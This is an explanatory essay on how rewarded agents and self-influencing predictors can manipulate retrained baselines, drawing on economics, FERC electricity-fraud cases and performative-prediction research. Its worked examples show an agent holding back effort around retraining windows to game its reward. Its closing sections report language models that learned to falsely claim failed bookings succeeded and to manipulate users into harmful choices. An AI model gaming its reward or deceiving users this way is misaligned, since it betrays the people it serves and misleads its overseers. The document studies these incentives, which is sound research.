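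That impossibility result doesn't carry over to a rewarded agent, since an agent in training cannot refuse its next prediction. Too much effort lowers its later rewards, just as too little raises them, which is why the running example has solutions such as x = 0.53. The confusion between effort and difficulty does carry over. It does not depend on a crude updating rule, because even an employer who reasons perfectly will misread a bad result if she is wrong about the effort behind it.

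Bhaskar and Mailath (2018), in *The Curse of Long Horizons*, study the same problem over many periods, with a choice between working and shirking. They prove that the gain from shirking grows at least in proportion to the time remaining, even though both sides eventually learn how hard the job is. Their proof assumes an additional condition on the possible results, which always holds when there are only two.

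Their explanation is a feedback between periods. To prevent shirking in the second-to-last period, the employer has to offer a large reward for success. With that reward on offer, the worker gains more if the employer enters the period underestimating how easy the job is. The employer then needs an even larger reward one period earlier, and so on back to the start.

The running example shows the same pattern. Suppose the agent counts all remaining rewards equally, and the designer multiplies the reward at each step by the factor that keeps effort at 1. The factor is 1 at the last step. One step earlier, an extra unit of outcome raises the last prediction by α, so the factor has to be 1 + α. With n steps left, it is 1 + nα. For α = 0.1 and 100 steps left, the designer has to multiply the reward by 11. If the later rewards had kept a factor of 1, today's factor would never need to exceed 2,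 so nearly all of the increase comes from the feedback. Bhaskar and Mailath likewise give an example in which the gain from shirking stays bounded once they remove the feedback.

In the paper's model, large rewards are expensive for the employer because a risk-averse worker demands compensation for the added risk. The paper concludes that in a very long relationship, it is never best for the employer to induce effort in every period.

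The result also depends on what the worker could earn elsewhere. If good performance raises that amount enough, long-run considerations favor working, as they do for Luo and colleagues' store manager. A laboratory experiment by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, supports this. Workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labor market, and introducing competition nearly eliminated the effect.

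### Do managers hold back?

Evidence from real firms is harder to interpret, because a target can rise after a good year for legitimate reasons. If a manager's region is booming, for example, a higher target may only reflect higher expected sales next year.

Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, argue that earlier tests can therefore find a ratchet effect where there is none. Their own test is based on how difficult managers consider their targets. By this measure, a manager is penalized for good performance only if it leads to a target that seems harder to reach than the last one, not just a higher one.

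Matějka and colleagues applied the test to high-level managers and executives, using nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. As in earlier studies, targets rose after good performance. But managers who had done well considered their next targets easier, so the researchers reject the hypothesis that ratcheting weakened incentives in their sample. The pattern was stronger where successful managers had more private information about future performance, and where long-term commitments were more credible.

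This is good evidence that a rising target does not establish that anyone is holding back. It is weaker evidence about a baseline that follows a mechanical rule. Suppose d, the easiness of the task, rises permanently by 1. The agent's outcome rises by 1, but after one update with α = 0.1, the prediction has risen by only 0.1. A survey would record good performance followed by an easier target. But an extra unit of effort raises later predictions by as much as before, and an agent with γ = 0.99 still keeps only 9 percent of the gain from that effort.

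If the good result came from luck, the prediction would rise even though the agent's prospects had not improved, and the next target would seem harder. The sign of the survey result can therefore depend on whether differences in performance come mainly from lasting conditions or from passing luck. For a trained agent, a designer can avoid this ambiguity by changing the update rule and seeing whether effort changes.

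The managers also differ from a rewarded agent because people set their targets. A superior who knows that a division did well through hard work can let its manager keep some of the gain, but nothing in squared-error training makes a predictor do the same.

### Retraining on a schedule

Most designers would collect a batch of results, retrain the baseline, and then use the same predictor for a while, rather than update it after every step. The agent's incentive to hold back then changes over each retraining cycle.

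Suppose the designer divides time into blocks of 10 steps, and the prediction throughout each block is the average outcome of the block before. An extra unit of outcome at any step raises the prediction by 0.1 for all 10 steps of the next block. The total increase is the same whichever step the extra unit comes from, but it arrives sooner if that step is near the end of the block. For step j of a block, the share is

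1 − (γ^(11 − j)/10) × (1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, it falls from 0.77 at the first step after retraining to 0.41 at the last step before the next retraining. An agent that knows the schedule holds back more as retraining approaches, and less once the new predictor is in place.

Retraining on only the latest results makes the incentive much worse, even though those results best reflect the agent's current policy. Suppose the designer uses only the last two steps of each block. For the first eight steps, the share is 1, because the predictor never trains on those outcomes. At steps 9 and 10, each extra unit raises the next 10 predictions by half a unit, and the shares are about −1.6 and −1.9. A negative share means the agent loses by doing well. At step 10, destroying a unit of outcome loses the agent 1 unit of reward now and gains it about 2.9 in the next block.

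The table gives the result when effort cannot fall below zero, so that the worst the agent can do is nothing.

| Steps used for retraining | Share at step 1 | Share at step 10 | Average outcome | Prediction | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Last 5 | 1 | −0.17 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Last 2 | 1 | −1.93 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The designer gets the highest average outcome from the shortest window, which is two steps. With that window, the agent idles for two steps and works at full effort for the other eight, whereas with the 10-step window it holds back a little all the time. The short window loses this advantage if the agent can also do damage. If lowering the outcome below zero takes the agent as much effort as raising it, the average outcome with the two-step window falls to 0.44 and the prediction to about −1.8.

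Short windows also let the agent keep earning reward. In the earlier examples, the average reward settled at zero because the prediction matched the average outcome. Here the prediction stays too low outside the window, so the agent collects the difference in every block. If the reward is money, the designer keeps paying even though outcomes have not improved.

A designer can detect this form of holding back by checking the predictor's accuracy on steps outside its retraining window. The predictor matches the outcomes inside the window except for noise, but it underestimates the others because the agent does better whenever its results don't count toward the next prediction. Checking accuracy only on the retraining data won't reveal the problem.

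The problem comes from using a few outcomes to set many predictions. If w outcomes determine a prediction that is used for n steps, each outcome counts n/w times in later rewards. For an agent that weights all rewards equally, the share for an outcome inside the window is 1 − n/w, which is negative when w is less than n. Discounting reduces the problem somewhat. With γ = 0.9 and blocks of 10 steps, the share stays positive at every step as long as the window covers at least the last six steps.

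To exploit a window, the agent must also be able to recognize it, for example from a clock or a change in the predictions. An agent that can't tell the steps apart has to choose the same effort for all of them, and its best choice is the average share, which is 0.44 for the two-step window.

### Inflated electricity baselines

Power markets have run into this problem in *demand response* programs, where a grid operator pays customers to use less electricity at times of high demand. Nobody can measure electricity that a customer didn't use, so the operator estimates the customer's normal consumption from past data and pays for the difference between this baseline and actual consumption. The customer therefore gains from using more electricity while the operator is collecting data, because that raises the baseline. This is the running example with the sign reversed, since the rewarded outcome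 is low consumption.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale power markets, has penalized several companies for exploiting this. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) for the Rumford Paper Company describes a paper mill in Maine that used about 95 megawatts (MW) of power and normally produced nearly all of it with its own generator. In 2007, an energy consultant proposed that the mill join a program run by ISO New England, the regional grid operator.

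The program set a customer's initial baseline from its average hourly grid purchases between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on its first five business days. During those hours, Rumford turned down its generator and bought electricity instead. Its purchases jumped to 30–45 MW just before 7 a.m. and fell back to 5–10 MW just after 6 p.m. After the five days, the mill ran its generator as before and claimed the difference as savings.

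The program continuously updated the baseline with new data, which should have corrected it, but the update left out any day on which the operator had accepted the customer's offer to save electricity. Without this rule, a customer that really cut its consumption would lower its own baseline and earn less for the same savings later. Rumford used the rule to keep its false baseline in place by offering savings every business day at the lowest permitted price, $50 per megawatt-hour. The market price was nearly always higher, so the operator accepted nearly every offer, and hardly any new data entered the baseline.

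The scheme ran from the end of July 2007 to early February 2008, so five days of data determined the payments for roughly 130 business days, or about 26 for each day in the window. Rumford expected to spend $120,000 on extra electricity and to recover it within a week. It eventually received $2.84 million, about 24 times that amount. New England's electricity customers paid $3.34 million in total, including the shares of the consultant and an intermediary, for savings that FERC's investigators concluded had never occurred.

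Freezing the baseline gave Rumford a full incentive to save more electricity from then on. The program paid the market price for any reduction beyond the amount offered, and with the baseline fixed, further savings would not have reduced later payments. In the running example's terms, the share was 1. Yet the mill never cut its consumption in response to the program. A fixed baseline restores the reward for additional effort, but if the customer inflated the baseline at the start, the program keeps paying for that inflation.

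Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations. It agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return the $2.84 million, but FERC accepted $3.04 million in total because the company was bankrupt. FERC also alleged that a second mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, had curtailed generation while the operator was measuring its baseline. FERC assessed penalties of $5 million on Lincoln, $7.5 million on the consulting firm and $1.25 million on the firm's managing partner (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program*, 2013).

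A baseball stadium in Baltimore is an example with a much shorter window. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) concerns Enerwise Global Technologies, which enrolled customers in an emergency program run by PJM, another grid operator. One of them was the Maryland Stadium Authority, which owns the ballpark at Camden Yards. PJM offered several ways to calculate a customer's normal consumption, and Enerwise mostly used one that compared consumption during an emergency with consumption in the hours around it on the same day.

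Customers like the stadium had up to two hours' notice of an emergency, so they knew when their consumption would count toward the baseline. Stadium staff testified that Enerwise had told them to "turn on everything" they could beforehand. Before a one-hour test in August 2009, they switched on the stadium lights, the ventilation and other equipment, then switched them off 15 minutes before the test began. They did much the same before three emergencies in 2010. The last time, witnesses noticed that the stadium lights were on when the Orioles weren't playing there and told PJM.

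The manipulation brought in no extra money. In the 2009 test, Enerwise's customers in the area together exceeded their commitment by more than the stadium's inflated figures contributed. For the 2010 emergencies, PJM refused to accept the same-day comparison, and the stadium met its commitment under a different method anyway. Enerwise had to return $20,726 in profits, but these came from enrolling the stadium's backup generators, which could not reliably run together. Enerwise also paid a $780,000 penalty.

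In both cases people planned their actions, and at Rumford a consultant explained the baseline rules to them. We know about these cases only because they came to light, so they don't show how common such schemes are. They do show how large the gain can be when a few days of data set the payments for months, and how easily a participant can find those days when the rules or an advance warning reveal them.

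## What happens when the baseline leads

An agent holds back to lower the predictions it will face later. It has no such reason if the current prediction will stay in place throughout its credit horizon. It can then only respond to that prediction, so the baseline leads.

### Three baselines that move first

- A *frozen* baseline never changes after the designer has fitted it.
- A *slowly retrained* baseline stays in place until the agent has settled on its best response. The designer then refits it to the resulting outcomes, without considering how the agent will respond to the new prediction.
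- An *anticipating* baseline is the prediction that gives the best result once the agent has responded to it. The best result can mean the highest outcome for the designer or the smallest error for the predictor.

All three baselines have the leader's timing, but only the anticipating baseline uses it, as the proactive decision-maker of Zrnic and colleagues does. A slowly retrained baseline corresponds to the slow agent that follows its partial derivative.

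In the running example, the choice of baseline makes no difference to effort, because the agent's best response is x = 1 at every value of b. If the designer freezes the baseline at 3, the agent still works at x = 1 and earns an average reward of −2. Slow retraining brings the prediction to 1. Minimizing prediction error while accounting for the agent's response also gives b = 1, so the leading baseline and the Nash baseline are the same. A designer who wants high outcomes gains nothing by choosing b here, because leading helps only if the agent's effort depends on the prediction.

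### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general definitions. Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data after the designer deploys a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the loss. A model is *performatively stable* if

θ_PS = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS),

and *performatively optimal* if

θ_PO = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

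A stable model predicts at least as well as any other model on the data that the stable model produces. An optimal model is the most accurate when each model is tested on the data it would itself produce. When the data come from an agent's best response, a stable prediction and that response form a Nash equilibrium, while an optimal prediction is the one a predictor would choose if it led and aimed for accuracy.

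Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In our version, with numbers we chose, a forecast p makes the chance of heads 0.6 + 0.2p.

| | Forecast | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast is almost 7 points too high, but its average error is smaller because overstating the chance of heads makes heads more likely and the coin easier to predict.

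### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. It measures the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
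- The *smoothness* constant β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. With a large β, a small shift in the data can change the fitted model a lot.
- The *strong convexity* constant γ is the least curvature of the loss. With a large γ, the loss rises steeply away from the best model, so a shift in the data moves that model less.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a baseline with the loss (y − b)²/2, both β and γ are 1. If the noise stays the same, retraining is therefore guaranteed to converge when the average outcome moves by less than one unit for each unit the prediction moves. The coin's chance of heads moves by 0.2 per unit, and a forecast that starts at 50 percent goes to 70, 74 and 74.8 percent. In the running example, the average outcome doesn't move at all, so one full retraining is enough.

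Retraining can fail if any of the three requirements is missing. In one counterexample, the loss is proportional to yθ, which has no curvature, and the outcome is y = εθ with θ between −1 and 1. Retraining then makes θ alternate between −1 and 1, however small ε is. For models with many parameters, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that when εβ/γ is just above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general games, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm.

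*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyzes the case where the average outcome is a straight-line function of the prediction. If the prediction is a single number b, the average outcome is s + kb, where s is the *stable signal*, the part that doesn't depend on the prediction. If k is strictly between −1 and 1, retraining converges to s/(1 − k) from any starting point. If k is 1 and s is positive, each retraining raises b by s, so there is no stable prediction.

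Two retrainings are enough to estimate k. Suppose the successive predictions are 1.00, 1.50 and 1.75. The second change is half as large as the first, so k = 0.5 and s = 1.50 − 0.5 × 1.00 = 1. The stable prediction is then 2, and the designer could set the baseline to that value directly. The method assumes that s and k stay constant and that noise has averaged out.

### A bonus for reaching the baseline

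A small change to the reward makes the agent's effort depend on b. Suppose the designer pays a bonus of 1 if y is at least b and nothing otherwise. For now, there is no noise, so y = x, and effort still costs x²/2. (This example and the variations on it are illustrations and come from no paper.)

An agent that takes b as fixed either works at x = b, just enough to meet the prediction, for a payoff of 1 − b²/2, or does nothing. Working is worthwhile as long as b²/2 is at most 1, so the agent exactly meets any prediction up to √2, or about 1.41. The average outcome is then b, so retraining leaves any prediction from 0 to √2 unchanged.

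If b is above √2, the agent produces 0. Full retraining then drops the prediction to 0, where it stays, because the agent now gets the bonus for producing 0.

| | Designer leads | Agent leads |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction b | 1.41 | 0 |
| Effort and outcome | 1.41 | 0 |
| Bonus | 1 | 1 |
| Agent's payoff net of effort | 0 | 1 |

A designer who wants the highest outcome and anticipates the agent's response sets b to √2, or slightly less, because the agent is indifferent at exactly √2. If the agent leads instead, it chooses x = 0, waits for the prediction to fall to 0 and still collects the full bonus, whereas the same choice earned it nothing under the reward y − b.

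The designer needs to know the agent's costs to find the best prediction. If effort costs 10 percent more than the designer thinks, the highest prediction the agent will meet is 1.35, so a baseline of 1.41 produces no effort. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a general version of this difficulty. Checking that a model is stable takes only the data it produces, but certifying that it is optimal means comparing it with every other model, with each judged on the data it produces.

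A designer who merely retrains gets a result that depends on the first prediction and on the size of the updates.

| First prediction | Final effort, frozen baseline | Final effort, full retraining | Final effort, each retraining closes a tenth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.29 |

Retraining never corrects a first prediction that is too low, because the agent matches it exactly and there is no prediction error to train on. If the first prediction is too high, small updates gradually lower it while the agent is idle, and the agent starts working again as soon as the prediction drops below √2.

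In Hardt's terms, the stable signal between 0 and √2 is zero and k is exactly 1, so nothing moves the prediction toward any particular value. The convergence condition of Perdomo and colleagues fails for the same reason. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge even when k is above 1, but in this example such a penalty does harm. If it divides each new prediction by 1.1, the target falls by 9 percent at every retraining, and the agent's effort falls with it to zero.

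### What noise does to the threshold

Noise removes this range of self-confirming baselines. If y = x + noise again, with normally distributed noise, an agent that aims exactly at b gets the bonus only half the time, so it may aim higher to make the bonus more likely.

When the noise is small, with a standard deviation of 0.1, an agent facing b = 0.98 chooses x = 1.14 to leave a safety margin. Full retraining includes this margin in the next target, and the agent adds another on top. Starting from 0, the predictions are 0, 0.24, 0.45, 0.64, 0.82, 0.98, 1.14 and 1.29. At 1.29, the agent gives up, the prediction drops back to 0 and the cycle repeats. When the standard deviation is 0.5, another margin is no longer worth adding once b reaches 0.80. Full retraining then ends at 0.80, whether the first prediction was 0 or 2.

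The starting point matters most where an agent can hit its target exactly, as it might when the outcome is a count of finished tasks. With a little noise, there may be no stable baseline.

Thresholds also cause problems outside this example. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. Such jumps violate the condition that a small change in the model shifts the data only a little.

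Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the predictor choose at random among several models. They prove that if a no-regret method produces a sequence of models, an equal mixture of them is approximately stable, no matter how the data respond. This means that no single model would have had a noticeably lower average error on the data that the mixture produced. Refitting to all past data is a no-regret method for squared error. The guarantee covers only prediction error, so the agent's effort under such a mixture can still be low.

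### A predictor that leads for accuracy

When a baseline anticipates the agent's response, the result depends on the baseline's goal, which can be far from the designer's. In one version of the threshold example, the outcome has no noise, but the record on which the predictor trains has measurement error with variance 0.1x, so harder work is harder to measure. At any b up to √2, the agent still works at x = b, and the predictor's average loss is 0.05b. An anticipating predictor therefore minimizes its loss by choosing b = 0, which gives the designer nothing. A predictor retrained without anticipating the agent's response would leave b where it started.

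Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, studied such a predictor for yes-or-no outcomes. If θ is the forecast and p the actual probability, the average squared error is

(θ − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term is the uncertainty of the outcome. An ordinary predictor can't change it, but a predictor whose forecasts influence p can reduce it by pushing p toward 0 or 1. In their model, p is a weighted average of the forecast and the probability without any influence. With a weight of 0.3 on the forecast and an uninfluenced probability of 70 percent, the model gives the following results.

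| | Forecast | Actual probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Most accurate forecast | 85% | 74.5% | 0.201 |

The predictor overstates the probability by 10.5 points, which reduces its average error by 0.009. If the weight on the forecast is 0.5 or more, the best forecast for any event with a probability above 50 percent is 100 percent.

The bias also depends on the predictor's horizon. If forecasts change too quickly for people to adapt before the next outcome, a predictor optimized only to predict that outcome gives a truthful forecast. If it is also optimized to predict the following outcome, it distorts its first forecast and gives a truthful second one.

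Anticipating a forecast's influence can be better than ignoring it when outcomes move away from forecasts, as when drivers crowd onto a road that an app describes as clear. With an influence of −0.3 and the same 70 percent, an ordinary forecast of 70 percent lowers the actual probability to 58 percent. A predictor that anticipates the response forecasts 59 percent, and the actual probability is 61 percent. Tsoy and colleagues show that the ordinary predictor's bias disappears over many rounds of retraining, although it still moves the probability further from its uninfluenced level than the anticipating predictor does.

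These results assume a linear response and a single probability to estimate. Tsoy and colleagues ran simulations in which the predictor has to learn how outcomes respond. The simulations converge to the same values, but they use the same linear model.

### Honest forecasts that influence their outcome

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a different way of scoring forecasts would solve this problem. A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its actual beliefs, as long as the report can't affect the outcome. If the report can affect the outcome, an honest forecast has to be a *fixed point*, a forecast that the forecaster still believes after announcing it.

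Their results are mostly negative. Every strictly proper scoring rule has cases where the only honest forecast does not earn the best score. If the response to forecasts is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, apart from forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

With the quadratic score and two outcomes, the error of the best-scoring forecast is at most half the sensitivity of the outcome to the forecast, so a sensitivity of 0.2 can produce an error of 10 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a specially designed rule can make the error arbitrarily small for two outcomes, but its stakes have to vary enormously between probabilities. No rule can do this for three or more outcomes.

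One of their examples is a newspaper forecast of a bank run. A forecast p makes the actual probability of a run

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all honest. Working through their formula with the quadratic score shows that the best-scoring forecast is none of these. It is 100 percent, which raises the actual probability of a run to 94.6 percent. The bank would have been fairly safe with a forecast of 10 percent, but the score doesn't count the cost of a bank run.

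A forecaster who advises on decisions has the same conflict of interest. *Joint Scoring Rules* notes that an expert rewarded for accuracy gains by steering the decision-maker toward actions with more predictable results. It shows that zero-sum competition between several experts removes this incentive. Making separate forecasts for different circumstances can leave the incentive in place. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove that classical scoring rules can fail to elicit correct forecasts even when the forecast does not affect the outcome within given circumstances.

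### Does a predictor trained on past data have this motive?

Most baseline predictors don't maximize a score in this way, because the designer fits them to recorded outcomes, which no new prediction can change. The gradient of the squared error therefore contains no term for the effect of b on future outcomes.

Oesterheld and colleagues agree that repeated updates lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions, if each update holds the outcome probabilities fixed while it improves the forecast. Treutlein and Hudson argue this in detail in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. The reply is therefore correct about the fitting step, but a designer usually does more than fit one predictor.

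Suppose the designer deploys several predictors, each trained only on past data, and keeps the one with the smallest error on the outcomes that follow. Each predictor can influence those outcomes, so this selection favors predictors that make outcomes easier to predict, even though their training did not reward that influence. Tuning the retraining schedule or the model's settings on live results has the same effect.

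The strength of this selection depends on how much the predictions influence outcomes. In the coin example, the average squared error of the dishonest forecast of 83.3 percent is only 0.004 lower than that of the honest one. The designer would need about 29,000 outcomes under each forecast to reduce the standard error of the comparison to half that difference. In the bank-run example, the honest forecast of 10 percent has an average squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for the honest forecast of 60 percent. If the designer could observe many similar banks, about 12 outcomes under each forecast would be enough.

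Even without selection, a predictor can bring about what it predicts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical case in which operators repeatedly ask a prediction system the same question, and the system accounts for how people reacted to its last answer. The answers keep changing until the system reaches one that remains true after people have heard it. The system doesn't need to aim for a particular result for this to happen.

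In the bank-run example, retraining moves a first forecast of 55 percent down to 10 percent and one of 65 percent up to 90 percent. Both final forecasts are honest, and the predictor has no preference between them. Using a predictor without a motive therefore removes the pull toward predictable outcomes, but the first forecast still determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

A predictor's accuracy can hide this influence. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people interacted repeatedly with what they took to be a predictive AI system. The system didn't update its predictions during the task, so in this report's terms it was a frozen baseline. Its accuracy still increased, because the participants changed their behavior. Someone who looked only at its accuracy could have concluded that the system was good at prediction.

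Economists have long worried about the opposite problem, that public forecasts might defeat themselves. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this concern to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis and proves that a predictor can always learn accurate forecasts efficiently if it can randomize. But he proves that forecasts can also match the actual probabilities perfectly and still have the largest possible average error.

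A simple example is an event that becomes certain if the forecast is above 50 percent, impossible if it is below, and as likely as not if it is exactly 50. A forecast of 50 percent always matches the event's true probability and has an average squared error of 0.25. Any other forecast would have a smaller error, but training only on the resulting data gives no reason to change a forecast that starts at 50 percent.

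## Evidence on whether trained agents influence their own baseline

The calculations so far show what an agent could gain by holding back, but not whether trained agents do it. This question involves three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

- *An incentive exists* if holding back would raise the agent's total reward. The reward formula, the retraining rule and the horizon settle this by arithmetic.
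- *Training finds the incentive* if agents learn to hold back more often when the baseline reacts to them than when it doesn't. Showing this takes a controlled comparison.
- *The agent pursues it knowingly* if it holds back because it has information about how the baseline will respond. The best evidence would be a change in behavior as soon as the agent learns of a new retraining schedule, before any further training.

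Krueger and colleagues say that a learner *pursues* an incentive if it performs the behavior the incentive favors. In this sense, a learner can pursue an incentive without knowing anything about it.

Small experiments show that training can find incentives of this kind. There is very little evidence that any agent knowingly manipulates a retrained baseline.

### A test that matches the running example

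Krueger and colleagues built simple environments, which they call unit tests, to see whether a learner exploits its influence on its own future data when its designer wants it to ignore that influence. In one, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| Reward | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

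Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1. The agent trains with γ = 0, so each action gets credit only for the immediate reward, and the agent should learn to defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

The table also applies to the running example if the agent can choose only full effort or none and the baseline predicts whatever the last outcome was. "Defect" means work and "cooperate" means idle. Working after working gives a reward of 1 − 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, and idling after idling gives 0. This comparison is an illustration and does not come from the paper. In this example, an agent that fails the test has learned to idle to keep its own baseline low.

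Ordinary policy-gradient learners almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it overwrites the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The reward table and each learner's γ stayed the same, but large populations often learned to cooperate, which counts as failure. Larger populations and shorter intervals between selections made failure more common.

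One reason is that selection has a longer time horizon than the learners do. It ranks them by their reward at the end of an interval, and that reward depends on what they did earlier in the interval. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection step with a policy-gradient method that maximized total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

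A designer runs this kind of selection loop by keeping the agents or settings with the highest reward after several retrainings. The relevant credit horizon is then the longest one anywhere in the process, which includes the designer's choices between runs.

### How a short-sighted learner can still hold back

Population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1, where selection depends on a single reward. Krueger and colleagues think the correlation between an agent's current and previous actions also affects selection. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so its current reward tends to be higher.

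In the paper's example of this, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so selection replaces one of the others with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, but the original earns −1/2 because its own earlier defection now lowers its reward. According to the reward table, both defectors earn −1/2 at the following step while the cooperators still earn 0, so selection starts to replace the defectors.

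The same correlation can mislead a single learner with no selection loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which here estimates the value of each action as its average past reward. The agent usually repeated its last action, so most of its rewards for cooperating or defecting came after it had just taken the same action. In 10 of 30 runs, it cooperated most of the time, and in longer runs the behavior persisted for 50,000 steps.

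This happened only after an artificial start, in which the researchers gave the agent an invented memory of a bad reward for defecting and set its previous action to "cooperate." Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. The result shows that the error is possible, but provides little evidence of how likely it is.

Comparing rewards earned against different predictions can mislead a rewarded agent. If an agent usually idles, its idling is scored against low predictions and may look better than working. A typical batch avoids this by comparing attempts against the same prediction.

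Another unit test uses a predictor, so it bears on the baseline rather than the agent. The predictor estimates two numbers that both average zero. If its estimate of the second number is above 0.5, the first number becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Such an estimate adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error but removes the first number's variance from the next error, so it lowers total error in the long run if that variance is large enough. Predictors trained by gradient descent alone kept their estimates near the true average of zero, but large populations of predictors under selection often did not. This result supports the earlier concern that choosing among predictors by their live accuracy can favor those that make outcomes easier to predict.

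### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy, *context swapping*, which rotates several learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward to improve what comes next in one copy, the next learner to enter that copy gets the benefit. In the running example, an agent that idled would lower the prediction for another agent.

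In the unit tests, context swapping brought cooperation close to its level without selection. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with T = 1, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. With Q-learning, swapping prevented the failure in every run.

In a simulated news service, showing an article to one type of user made those users more interested in similar articles and changed how often they came back. Population-based training raised the recommender's accuracy sooner but also changed the users faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60 percent. Swapping recommenders between copies of the environment did not noticeably reduce the change. Krueger and colleagues suggest that swapping is unsuitable here because the copies drift apart, and a recommender that suits one may not suit another.

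These 2020 experiments show that training can find the incentive even when each learner's horizon is too short to include it, but they can't show how often this happens in large systems. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, has a single parameter. A limited search of papers published since 2021 found no replication.

### Agents that influence whoever evaluates them

Researchers have also studied the closely related question of whether an agent will change the people who judge it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze a decision problem in which a person's reward function depends on a mental state that the AI's actions can change. In one example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it changes his views, and he rates each later one at 100.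 Influencing him therefore yields a net gain from the third step on.

A general theorem covers cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible switch from one to the other. If influence raises the average long-run reward by more than a fixed margin, every optimal policy uses it once the horizon is long enough. Influence on a retrained baseline is reversible, because predictions rise again when the agent resumes work, so the agent has to keep holding back to keep them low.

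A longer horizon can also remove an incentive. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that gains from clickbait over one step but later loses its users' trust. A system that counted that loss would avoid clickbait.

One test of whether a system has influenced someone is to compare what happened with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. If doing nothing means making no effort, this test gives an odd result for a baseline. The agent that works at x = 1 counts as influencing the baseline, because the prediction rises to 1, while the idle leader doesn't. A designer needs to compare the agent's behavior instead with how it would behave if its actions couldn't change the prediction.

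Carroll and colleagues note that retraining a model of a person's preferences may not undo influence on those preferences, because someone whose views have changed may endorse the new ones. Likewise, a baseline retrained on an idle agent's results will keep predicting low results. Their paper is theoretical, so it shows when incentives for influence exist but not whether agents learn to act on them in training.

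In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly updated a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one environment, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-style chat, some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior. Even when these users made up 2 percent of the population, the model learned to encourage such behavior in them while treating the others appropriately.

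The clearest example of a model influencing its later ratings comes from a simulated environment where users ask whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it had a good experience in the simulation and could give higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

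It also differs from a retrained baseline in two ways. The simulated users were fixed language models, not retrained on the agent's results, so the agent could only steer them into a more favorable state. In several of the environments, the bad behavior earned a better rating immediately, whereas an agent that lowers its baseline has to give up reward first. That sacrifice should be harder to learn through training.

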